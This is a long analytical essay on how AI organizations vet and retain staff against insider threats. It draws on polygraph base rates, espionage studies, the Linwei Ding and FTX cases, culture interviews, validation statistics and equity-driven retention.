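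The National Research Council recommended that if agencies use the polygraph at all, a failed test should only trigger an investigation. Doctors treat many screening tests this way, but they usually have a more accurate second test, and the polygraph has none. A second test can still help even if it is no better than the first. In the example with 1,000 candidates, if the employer investigated all 161 flagged people with the same error rates as the screen, it would clear about 125 of the 147 innocent candidates but also about four of the 14 betrayers. Betrayers would then make up 1.1 percent of the people still eligible, compared with 0.7 percent if everyone flagged were rejected. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since someone who lies calmly may get through both.

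The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie detector test, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008). The ban covers voice stress analyzers and similar devices, so it might also cover software marketed as able to judge honesty from a candidate's voice. Governments are exempt, and the federal government may test contractors' employees who do intelligence or counterintelligence work. Security firms and drug companies may test some applicants. Private employers may also ask an employee to take a polygraph test if they reasonably suspect the employee was involved in a specific loss, but the employee can refuse.

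None of these exemptions covers an ordinary AI company hiring a researcher. Employers also may not ask about earlier results, so a company recruiting a former intelligence officer can't ask how she did on the government's polygraph.

### Spies who had passed vetting

After John Walker, a US Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years, was arrested in 1985, the Defense Department founded a research center, PERSEREC, to study why trusted people betray their employer. Herbig's report for the center covers 209 Americans involved in espionage or related offenses since 1947. When their offenses began, 138 of them held security clearances, which the government grants only after a background investigation. Another 62 held none, and the status of nine is unknown. At least 12 of the 62 used classified information that they remembered or had kept from earlier work, so they had presumably passed vetting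 too.

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) covers 83 people convicted of crimes that involved removing Defense Department material. Of the 70 whose clearance status was known, 53 held a clearance when they started. Many of the same cases probably appear in both studies, so the second is only partly independent evidence.

These numbers don't show that vetting usually fails, because people with clearances have access to the secrets and would make up most of the spies even if vetting worked well. The studies also leave out the much larger number of people who passed vetting and stayed loyal, the applicants whom vetting rejected or discouraged, and the spies whose cases never became public.

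The evidence on when people formed the intent to steal is more useful. Jaros and colleagues found signs that nine of the 83 had sought a particular job in order to take material from it, but no such evidence for the other 74. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, likewise argues that a hidden plan at the time of hiring is less common than a later change in circumstances that makes spying attractive.

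Both types appear in Herbig's report. Kendall Myers had already agreed to spy for Cuba when he went to work at the State Department, where he later held a Top Secret clearance. Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer working as a defense contractor, was 59 when he began an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student he had met at a conference. He was soon sending her classified information to help with her research. A better investigation might have exposed Myers, but no investigation of Bishop as a young officer could have found an intention he formed decades later.

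This limits any test that an employer gives only once. If nine in 83 is typical, only about two of the 20 future betrayers in the example already intend harm when they apply. A screen that detects only existing intent has a 70 percent chance of flagging each of those two. The other 18 do not yet differ from innocent candidates, so the screen flags them at the same 15 percent rate. It would catch about four of the 20, and the share of future betrayers would fall only from 2 percent of applicants to 1.9 percent of those who pass. The true share with early intent could be higher, because a lack of evidence in public records proves little and vetting may already have turned some infiltrators away. But that share would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion much.

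A screen for lasting traits, such as greed or contempt for rules, could do better, because those may be present years before the crime. But traits are only part of the explanation. Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat* lists four conditions for serious betrayal: an opportunity, a motive, a weakening of inhibitions such as moral values, loyalty or fear of getting caught, and an event that triggers the decision. An interviewer can learn something about a candidate's values but can't foresee a later demotion or divorce. In the study by Jaros and colleagues, a setback at work, such as a demotion or losing a clearance, contributed to the decision in 20 of the 83 cases.

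Money was the most common motive, with 40 cases, but Jaros and colleagues found few signs of debt and attributed most of these cases to greed, which credit checks may miss. Ideology, which includes opposition to government policies, came second with 25 cases, so selecting candidates for their convictions does not ensure loyalty.

Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, concluded from 117 cases that people who had held positions of trust for years posed a greater risk than young recruits. The government nevertheless spent most of its effort on initial screening. Warning signs often appear after that screening. In 32 of the 83 cases that Jaros and colleagues studied, someone had seen worrying behavior or a change in behavior before the arrest, and in 21 the perpetrator had told somebody outside the scheme about it.

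Unlike a confession to a friend, a change in behavior is not strong evidence. Many loyal employees go through a divorce or get angry about a demotion, and these studies include no count of them. Without that count, an employer can't tell whether such a change raises the probability of betrayal from one in a thousand to one in ten, or hardly at all.

### Vetting at AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to spend heavily on protection against spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies are recruiting from US intelligence agencies and that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. This hiring suggests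 that the companies are worried about espionage, but it doesn't show whether their vetting works.

Companies have published more about technical security than about how they vet staff. When Anthropic tightened security for its models in May 2025, it said that two people would have to authorize access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It did not require its security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders.

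In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access would allow. It is mainly about foreign employees, most of whom would need only a check of their legal status and a search of government lists. People who work with unreleased models would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could copy model weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting.

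Foreign background alone would be a very poor screen. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, so a rule that flagged them all would raise far more false alarms than the screen in the example. Jaros and colleagues found no demographic profile among convicted insiders, except that nearly all were men.

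California law complicates deeper checks. An employer that commissions an investigative report from an outside firm must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. A witness from the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies shouldn't have to share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give companies only a recommendation. That would protect sources but make it harder for candidates to correct mistakes, and when few candidates are threats, most of those given a bad recommendation will be innocent.

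The clearest court case of insider theft in AI is Linwei Ding's. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding, a Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to prosecutors, Google hired him in 2019, and in May 2022 he began copying confidential files about its AI computing systems to a personal account. He pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work. The gap of about three years between his hiring and the first copying fits the pattern in the espionage studies, though it doesn't prove that he joined without a plan to steal.

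In a second case, which has led only to a charge, prosecutors in October 2026 accused an OpenAI engineer of secretly installing a recording device in a conference room (Associated Press, *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). OpenAI dismissed him. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised concerns about the company's security since before it launched ChatGPT in 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Researchers cited in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter limits on what employees can reach.

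### FTX and trust in shared values

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had secretly let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use billions of dollars of customers' deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He was also a prominent effective altruist who said he was making money to give it away. His foundation, the FTX Future Fund, had promised more than $100 million in grants, some for AI safety.

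The charities that worked with him had to decide whether to trust him, much as an employer does with a candidate, and his professed values seem to have counted in his favor. But about half of Alameda's staff, including a co-founder, had left in 2018, before FTX existed, partly over how he handled risk and business ethics. Time magazine reported in 2023 that several of them had warned leaders of the effective altruism movement that he was untrustworthy. A law firm later investigated for Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's organizations, and found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. This doesn't contradict the reported warnings, which concerned his character and management and came before the crimes.

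A reference check could have uncovered those concerns, since it wasn't hard to find out who had left, but not a theft that hadn't happened yet. Bitter departures from start-ups are also common, and few of the founders involved turn out to be criminals. It would have been sensible to respond to such a warning with a closer look, as the National Research Council recommended for failed polygraph tests, and ask who supervised him and what separated his exchange from his trading firm.

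The answers would have been alarming. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told the court that he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls, and that many of the group's companies seemed never to have held a board meeting. A large donor or grantee could have asked about the board without seeing any confidential accounts. Auditors approved FTX's accounts for 2021, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission later accused one of the firms of failing to understand the risk posed by the exchange's relationship with Alameda. A better audit would have checked whether customers' deposits were still there and whether Alameda had to follow the same rules as other customers. According to trial testimony, Alameda didn't have to, because FTX's software let its balance fall below zero.

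Bankman-Fried may have been sincere about doing good. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fit that view. She was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, but if she was right, he resembles the employee who hides a bad test result to protect the cause. An interviewer who asked about his values could have judged him strongly aligned with the mission.

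Shared values alone don't explain the trust placed in FTX, since professional investors with no interest in effective altruism also gave it large sums after doing their own checks. People remember this case because it ended in disaster. Nobody has counted how often charities trusted a donor for similar reasons and were right, so we can't judge from this case how much shared values should count as evidence of honesty.

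### Safeguards after hiring

Even with good screening, the chance of having hired at least one future betrayer grows with every hire. At the rates in the example, that chance is 64 percent (1 − .98⁵⁰) for 50 people hired without the screen and 30 percent with it. For 200 people, it is 98 percent without the screen and 76 percent with it. An organization of that size should plan as if it employs someone who will betray it.

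Limiting access can reduce the danger more than the screen does. If only ten of the 200 screened employees can copy the model weights, the chance that one or more of those ten will become a betrayer is about 7 percent. The engineer from the earlier sections can do most of her work without being one of the ten, and the employer can reserve its most intrusive vetting for people who are. None of the 23 offenders for whom Jaros and colleagues could compare clearance with stolen material had taken anything classified above their own level. Access should also end when the work that requires it ends, because Wood and Wiskoff found that some people began spying after leaving the job that had given them access to secrets.

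The limits have to cover people the company never interviewed. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorized users reached an unreleased Anthropic model through a contractor's access. But RAND, a research institute that studied security rules in seven industries, warns that excessive requirements could slow innovation and burden small firms.

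Two-person approval means that nobody can take a dangerous step alone, such as copying model weights to another machine. If 2 percent of staff would betray the employer and the system picks the second person at random, both people would be willing in about one pair in 2,500. The protection is weaker in practice because a busy colleague may approve every request without reading it, and betrayers sometimes have help. In Wood and Wiskoff's database, 43 percent of spies acted with partners or in groups, though some of those partners were relatives or friends outside the workplace. Letting employees choose their own approver would remove much of the protection.

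Audits can catch what approval misses. Just Security recommends that AI companies record employees' exchanges with internal models, because a model can produce sensitive information that was never in a stored file. Computer records are not enough, because most of the offenders whose methods Jaros and colleagues could trace had carried the material out, often in a bag. The researchers therefore recommend random physical inspections and fewer places to print. Ten offenders had memorized what they wanted, which no inspection would find. An advantage of random checks over a hiring screen is that they apply to everyone and nobody loses a job because of a false alarm.

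Managers can also make a triggering event less dangerous. Jaros and colleagues recommend teaching the people who deliver disciplinary notices how to calm conflicts, and helping employees return to normal work after a demotion or suspension. Both measures cost little and are worth taking even if they never prevent a theft.

All of these measures work better if colleagues report what they see. In nine of the 32 cases where somebody had noticed worrying behavior, Jaros and colleagues found no sign that anyone reported it. People may keep quiet because they don't want to ruin a colleague over a suspicion, so a report should lead to a discreet check, not immediate punishment. They may also fear for their own jobs, especially if they suspect the boss. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that some FTX employees discovered Alameda's special treatment months before the collapse and raised it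 with management, and that one of them later lost her job. A dishonest chief executive can bury any report that goes no further than his office, so staff need a way to reach a board member or an outside body with the power to investigate. They also need a guarantee against retaliation, even if an honest report turns out to be wrong.

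## How safety-focused AI organizations screen, and what is known of the results

An AI organization can use access rules to restrict who copies its models, but whether a researcher reports a result that embarrasses her own team depends on her character and motives. Safety-focused organizations commonly say that they look for people who share their mission.

Much of a researcher's work is hard to supervise, and she may learn secrets that others would pay for. She will also soon help choose her colleagues. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute with just over 40 staff, planned to roughly double in size within 12 to 18 months, according to its job advertisement *Recruiter*. In an organization growing that fast, people interview candidates within a year of joining.

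High pay is a newer concern. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers, before any shares. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly expressed concern about whether the company can keep employees who are committed to its mission when the financial rewards are so large. An employer that pays this much needs some way other than a low salary to deter people who mainly want money.

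### Anthropic's culture interview

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task, according to Axios' *Scoop*, published in August 2026. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up on AI because of safety concerns and its shares became worthless as a result. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee told Axios that interviewers get suggested questions but no full script, which may explain the difference. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

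Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said that the company has held culture interviews since its first day. The question about the stock seems to be newer. Two former employees said it wasn't part of the process in their time, and posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025.

Candidates have to explain their motives well before this interview. Fortune (2025) reported that the application form has included the question "Why Anthropic?", with space for 200 to 400 words. Recruiters ask about the mission again in the first phone call, according to *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, a guide by the coaching company interviewing.io that draws on conversations with Anthropic engineers. The guide says that candidates fail the culture interview more often than any other round, and that interviewers make hiring decisions by consensus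 where they can. Because interviewing.io sells coaching for the interview, it has a reason to make it sound difficult, though the guide attributes the claim about failures to Anthropic's recruiters.

A high failure rate doesn't show that an interview is valid. If the culture interview rejects many people whom the technical interviewers wanted, knowing whether those rejections are correct is even more important.

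### Notes, work tests and references

The safety team at Google DeepMind asks applicants for a note with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit for the job and one on why they want it. The team asks for "simple blunt language" and real reasons, and promises that a person will read the note. It finds mission alignment especially hard to judge from a CV, so it urges people who haven't worked on extreme risks from AI to explain why they want to start. Applicants who pass this stage have a short screening interview, which the team designed so that practice wouldn't help much. A few then go on to about four longer interviews.

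Google DeepMind's advertisement may do some of the screening, because candidates who would be unhappy on the team can find that out before applying. The team writes that it prefers producing evidence to campaigning and concentrates more on future systems than current ones. It also acknowledges that this focus has probably made it late to some useful work on today's models. The team says it wrote this down to attract people who like the approach.

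Smaller organizations rely more on samples of work. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, advertised a job helping to run its recruitment in *Hiring Associate*. The stages after the initial application are a paid remote work test and an interview, and GovAI checks references for every candidate it interviews. To hire its recruiter, FAR.AI used a phone screen, a task test, in-depth interviews, a half-day work trial and finally reference checks.

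BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk, reports employers' views in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. Hiring managers wanted people who could explain in their own terms why the work matters, and who had ideally made career choices that reflected this. Most of the employers had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies. BlueDot also says that these organizations see its own free course as a strong signal of motivation. BlueDot benefits from this claim, and someone drawn mainly by a job that may pay over $100,000 a year might also complete 30 hours of study.

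These employers may mean different things by mission alignment. In a guide for candidates, Yong, a machine-learning researcher, and Joseph, a manager of research programs, warn that AI safety interviews aren't standardized and that teams within one organization often interview differently. Some interviewers may also judge whether a candidate's research interests match the team's current direction, but such a match is closer to agreement about strategy than to commitment.

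### How much agreement to ask for

Effective altruists have argued for years about how strictly to screen candidates. Those who favor strict screening say an employer should consider what a person will do after leaving as well as in the job, because every job gives its holder skills, contacts and a reputation to use elsewhere. A research group may train a gifted engineer who later works against it. This argument has some force, but it asks an interviewer to predict someone's conduct five or ten years ahead at an employer that may not exist yet, when the evidence for predicting conduct in the job itself is already weak.

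The dispute is sharper for some roles than for others. Hardly anyone thinks that an accountant at a safety organization needs a theory of how AI could go wrong. But accountants can become finance directors, who have a say in strategy. Some managers conclude that an employer must either ask for alignment from the start or quietly limit how far people hired without it can rise, which is unpleasant for everybody. GovAI's advertisement takes a middle course, listing excitement about the mission as essential but naming care with repetitive, detailed work as the most important quality. That seems right for someone who has to keep thousands of candidate records in order.

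A different objection for research roles is that an organization that forecasts AI progress has partly decided its forecasts in advance if it hires only people who are sure that AI will soon match humans at most tasks. Google DeepMind's definition of mission alignment includes believing that such AI might come soon and that it could threaten humanity's existence, though the team says its members disagree considerably about the details and the best plan. The word "might" makes the first condition mild, since someone who sees a one in ten chance of such AI coming soon could accept it. If interviewers applied the condition more strictly, the people they hired would again share errors that make a group's average judgment less reliable.

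Other critics think that safety organizations pay too little attention to attitudes. Some experienced professionals who have applied for these jobs complain that employers start with timed skill tests and examine reliability and response to mistakes late or not at all. They argue that employers should look for attitudes first because skills are easier to teach.

Testing attitudes late in the process is easier to defend than these critics allow. GovAI describes having to find the best 30 people among 15,000 applications, or one in 500. At that scale, an early test of attitudes would have to rely on short written answers, which are far easier to fake than a working analysis. The critics have a stronger case against employers that never assess attitudes at all, since a reference can easily tell them whether a candidate misses deadlines and hides mistakes.

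### What candidates know in advance

Bloomberg reported that people applying to Anthropic were spending an average of $4,600 on private interview coaching. Aline Lerner, the founder of interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars can raise someone's salary by $200,000. On those figures, the coaching would pay for itself within a year, on average, if it raised the chance of an offer by 2.3 percentage points, though it isn't clear whether coaching works.

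Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) encourages candidates to practice their answers with its AI model, Claude, and suggests asking Claude what the company values in candidates. It forbids AI help during live interviews unless the interviewer allows it. Letting candidates practice with Claude is fair to those who can't afford a coach, but it means that interviewers learn little from a good answer to a predictable question, because nearly everyone can prepare one.

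Asking for disagreement becomes less useful once candidates know to expect it. According to interviewing.io's guide, Anthropic's interviewers look for skepticism and respond better to thoughtful criticism than to enthusiasm. That is a sensible thing to look for, but any candidate can now read about it. The guide also says that sincere answers are messier than rehearsed ones, may begin in the wrong place and correct themselves, and have some emotion in them. A careful reader can rehearse these features too. The guide says that experienced interviewers can tell the difference, but it offers no evidence, and in most experiments people barely beat chance at spotting lies.

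In principle, follow-up questions make it harder to invent an answer. Exponent, another coaching company, says interviewers may spend several minutes probing a single answer. But according to interviewing.io, these follow-ups are mostly about how the candidate felt at the time and feels now. An employer can ask a former colleague whether a candidate objected to a decision, but nobody can confirm how she felt about it. A candidate who describes her emotions fluently may therefore do better than one who took the same risk but finds it hard to talk about.

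With the loose script, candidates can't memorize answers because they can't predict the questions. But their answers are also harder to compare than in a structured interview. An employer could keep the questions unpredictable and the answers comparable by drawing questions from a large bank and scoring every answer against the same written standard. Anthropic may already have such a standard, but it hasn't published one.

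### Words, sacrifices and samples of work

The practices differ most in what a good result costs the candidate.

| Practice | Can she prepare the wanted answer? | Is the scoring structured? | What does a good result cost her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay or note on motives | Yes | No public standard | An hour or two |
| Question about the stock falling to zero | Largely | No public standard | Nothing |
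| Account of a past moral quandary | Partly, but others may know the facts | No public standard | Nothing, unless the choice was costly |
| GovAI's paid work test | Only by having the skill | Reviewers grade it | Some hours, which GovAI pays for |
| FAR.AI's half-day trial | Partly | No public standard | Half a day |
| References | She can choose whom to name | No public standard | Years of decent conduct, if referees are frank |
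| Past career choices | No, because they have already happened | No public standard | Sometimes a great deal |

Candidates own no shares when they answer the question about the stock, so they lose nothing by saying they would give them up. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. They thought the interviewer didn't seem to like this answer. One person's impression is weak evidence, and the interviewer may have disliked the reasoning more than the conclusion. But almost anyone with a family and a mortgage would be unhappy to lose most of their savings. If interviewers mark candidates down for admitting this, they penalize honesty and reward people who have guessed what the company wants.

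The question would work better if interviewers didn't treat cheerfulness as the right answer. A candidate can dread losing the money and still support the decision, which is what an employer should hope for.

A past sacrifice can be much stronger evidence of commitment than an answer about a hypothetical one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all candidates are committed to the mission. When asked about a hypothetical loss, 95 percent of the committed candidates and 85 percent of the others give a good answer. Of those who answer well, 53 percent are committed, so the interviewer has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that 40 percent of committed candidates and 10 percent of the others have made a real sacrifice for the cause that the employer can check. Of those who have, 80 percent are committed. Among those who haven't, the share is still 40 percent, so the absence of a sacrifice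 is only weak evidence against commitment. Many committed people have never had the chance, or the savings, to give anything up.

References cover a much longer period than an interview, and the referee has less to gain from a flattering answer than the candidate does. According to interviewing.io's guide, Anthropic asks referees specifically about conflict and ethical friction at work, which is more useful than asking whether the candidate was pleasant. The guide also advises candidates to line up strong references before they apply, so an employer that wants a less selective picture has to ask those referees who else worked closely with the candidate.

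Work tests and trials show skill directly, and they can show a little about character if the employer designs them to. For example, the employer could give the engineer a set of results that contains an error in the organization's favor, and see whether she mentions it. She would know she was being assessed, but not that the error was part of the test. However, most people can behave well for half a day, and a person who reports an error to a prospective employer might hide one from an angry manager. Paying candidates for the test, as GovAI does, doesn't weaken it, because they can't fake the skill whether or not they are paid. Payment also allows people to take part who couldn't afford to work for nothing.

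### Why nobody has shown that the screening works

No AI safety organization seems to have published a study comparing candidates' scores at hiring with what they did afterwards. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* sets out the company's values and describes its interviews but gives no results. Job advertisements from Google DeepMind, GovAI and FAR.AI don't give any either. Some of these employers may have checked privately. Anthropic uses Claude to transcribe interviews and analyze hiring data, so it at least has records that such a check could use.

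A small organization couldn't produce such a study even if it tried. Suppose scores in its culture interview really do correlate at .20 with something useful, such as colleagues' ratings two years later of how readily a person reports bad news. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5 percent significance level, the organization needs about

n = (2.80 / arctanh(r))² + 3

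people. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the significance level, and .84, which comes from the 80 percent. The function arctanh stretches correlations onto a scale where the standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true value. For r = .20, arctanh(r) is .203 and n is 194.

Those 194 must be people the organization hired, because it never learns how rejected candidates would have behaved. If it hired them partly for their high scores, range restriction lowers the observed correlation, so the study needs more people. The table assumes that the employer selects on the interview score alone.

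| Who gets hired | Correlation among those hired | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates with all scores | .20 | 194 |
| The top half | .12 | about 520 |
| The top tenth | .08 | about 1,120 |

An organization that hires 20 people a year would take almost ten years to reach 194 rated hires and 56 years to reach 1,120, or longer if some recruits leave before anyone can rate them, as happens in practice. A smaller study isn't much use because its estimate would be too imprecise. If 40 hires gave a correlation of exactly .20, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −.12 to .48, so the interview might be worthless or better than most tests on the market.

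Several small employers could pool their results if they asked similar questions and scored the answers in the same way, but at present they don't. An employer could also reduce range restriction by recording interview scores but withholding them from the people making some of the hiring decisions. Few managers would agree to this, because they could end up hiring someone whose interview had raised concerns. Anthropic, with 5,300 employees, is large enough to run the study alone, provided that it kept comparable scores and didn't change the questions too much. Even that number is probably too small for studying rare events such as theft of model weights.

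### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Without validation studies, people in the field judge screening by well-known cases. In April 2025 three researchers, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left the research organization Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces and training data for AI. Dyos reported for Fortune that Mechanize aimed to automate every aspect of human labor, while other companies were trying to automate particular departments or tasks.

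Many effective altruists were dismayed, because they had thought of Epoch as part of the effort to make AI safe and some of its former staff were now trying to speed AI up. Critics said the move would damage trust and make it harder for Epoch to raise money, and some concluded that organizations should screen more carefully for shared values.

It isn't clear which screen the founders would have failed. Epoch said at its launch that its purpose was to study trends in machine learning and forecast the arrival of AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. A person can do that well while hoping such AI arrives soon. Besiroglu was one of Epoch's seven founding members, so nobody hired him into an existing culture. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said during the dispute that on balance he supported faster AI development. He worried about concentrated power and people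 gradually losing influence, but not much about a violent takeover by AI.

This looks mostly like honest disagreement that outsiders hadn't noticed. Mechanize's founders thought that rapid economic growth would do enormous good and that the case for catastrophe was weak. One of them had said publicly that he expected human-level AI to be 30 to 40 years away. The public record doesn't show whether their views changed while they were at Epoch. Donors who supported Epoch because they assumed it shared their fears had the most reason to feel let down. Asking its leaders directly about their views would have been more useful than a better interview for junior staff.

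A screen strict enough to turn away everyone who doubted that AI was dangerous would also have given readers with the same doubts less reason to believe Epoch's forecasts. Epoch was valuable partly because people with different expectations about AI could trust its numbers.

### OpenAI employees who risked their equity

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. OpenAI's exit papers included a promise not to criticize the company, and employees who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. His shares were worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his wealth, according to a New York Times report that June. After Vox published the terms in May, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back anyone's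 vested shares and released former employees from the promise.

In June, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

Hiring Kokotajlo might be called a mistake if OpenAI wanted loyal staff, but it worked if OpenAI wanted people who took the dangers of AI seriously enough to act on them. His opinion of the company changed while he worked there. An interviewer in 2022 could have asked what he would do if he came to distrust it, but neither of them could have known whether that would happen.

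The case is also about as strong a test of commitment as an employer will ever see. Kokotajlo expected his refusal to cost him a lot of money, and the evidence about his motives is no weaker because he kept his shares. His refusal shows that he meant what he said about OpenAI, though not that he was right. The engineer who promised in her interview to speak up about an unsafe release has given no comparable evidence of her commitment.

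The people who signed the exit papers are harder to judge. Some may have had no criticism to make, and others may have had children to support or wanted to stay on good terms with former colleagues. An employer that treated every signature as a sign of weak character would misjudge many of them. An employer that selects people who care more about the mission than the share price should also expect some of them to eventually act against its wishes for the sake of the mission.

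### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to staff a new AI laboratory by offering very large sums to researchers at other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Meta disputed that such offers were common. Within weeks, several well-known OpenAI researchers had moved to Meta.

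Amodei said that far fewer people had left Anthropic, and that some had refused even to talk to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He offered this as a sign that they believed in the mission, and it may be one. But nobody outside the companies knows how many people at each received offers or how large the offers were, so we can't compare refusal rates.

The people who left OpenAI for Meta may have been sincere when OpenAI hired them. One became chief scientist of Meta's new laboratory, a job that would tempt an ambitious researcher at any salary. Others may have thought that OpenAI's mission no longer set it apart from its competitors, in which case they weren't betraying it by moving to Meta. Some surely wanted the money. If OpenAI had hired them for their skill, this shows only that skilled people will move for enough money.

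Refusals can also be temporary. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down a package from Meta that might have been worth up to $1.5 billion over several years. Meta called that description of the offer inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta that October, so his earlier refusal was not proof of lasting devotion to his company.

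### Retention when shares are rising

Amodei credits selective hiring for Anthropic's ability to keep its staff, and says two employees who left came back within two weeks and apologized, according to Moneycontrol's *Anthropic News* (2026). The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI.

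Either good screening or good management could produce these retention numbers. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), Amodei has said that he spends a third of his time, perhaps 40 percent, on the company's culture. If that effort makes people want to stay, retention could be high even if the interviews picked candidates at random.

The larger difficulty is the shares. Employees usually earn their shares gradually over several years and lose the remainder if they leave. In the notation used earlier for job applicants, with e for the yearly value of the shares an employee would lose by going, she stays if

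w + e + m > v

where w is her salary, m is what the mission is worth to her and v is the best offer from elsewhere. Suppose her salary is $400,000, the shares are worth $3 million a year, and a rival offers $2.5 million a year in total. She stays even if she cares nothing for the mission, because $3.4 million is more than $2.5 million. If the share price fell by two thirds, staying would be worth $1.4 million, and only people who valued the mission at more than $1.1 million a year would turn the rival down. Retention is informative about commitment after a fall in the share price, and Anthropic's shares have mostly gone the other way.

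In May 2025, shortly before Meta's offers, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. After it sold shares to the public in November 2026, its market value was $1.35 trillion, about 22 times as much (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). An employee who refused Meta while holding shares worth $5 million would have ended up with roughly $110 million, or somewhat less because Anthropic issued new shares in between. She couldn't have known this in 2025, but if she thought the shares might well rise fivefold, refusing was a reasonable investment even though it looked like a sacrifice.

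Fore reported that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial share price, and the price had risen 26 percent by the end of November. Stakes varied widely. An estimated 598 employees besides the founders held more than $100 million each, and recent recruits probably held far less. Outsiders cannot tell which of these employees would have stayed for an ordinary salary.

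The reasons people give for joining are no more revealing in these conditions. Amodei asks new hires who chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says this has led competitors to copy some of the practices, which may be very valuable. But what a new hire tells those companies is weak evidence of her motive, because her chief executive asked her to say it.

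Departures will also become harder to interpret once employees can sell their shares. Someone who leaves may have lost interest in the mission, or may now be able to afford a job at a small nonprofit that pays a quarter as much. Leaving for the nonprofit would be better evidence of commitment than staying another year at Anthropic.

Donations could also be informative, since an employee doesn't get the money back whatever happens to the share price. Anthropic matches donations of equity one for one, up to a quarter of an employee's grant, but the donor still gives up the full value of the shares she donates. However, a donation is clearer evidence of generosity than of agreement with the company's purpose. And if managers began to treat donations as a sign of commitment, employees who wanted promotion would have a reason to donate.
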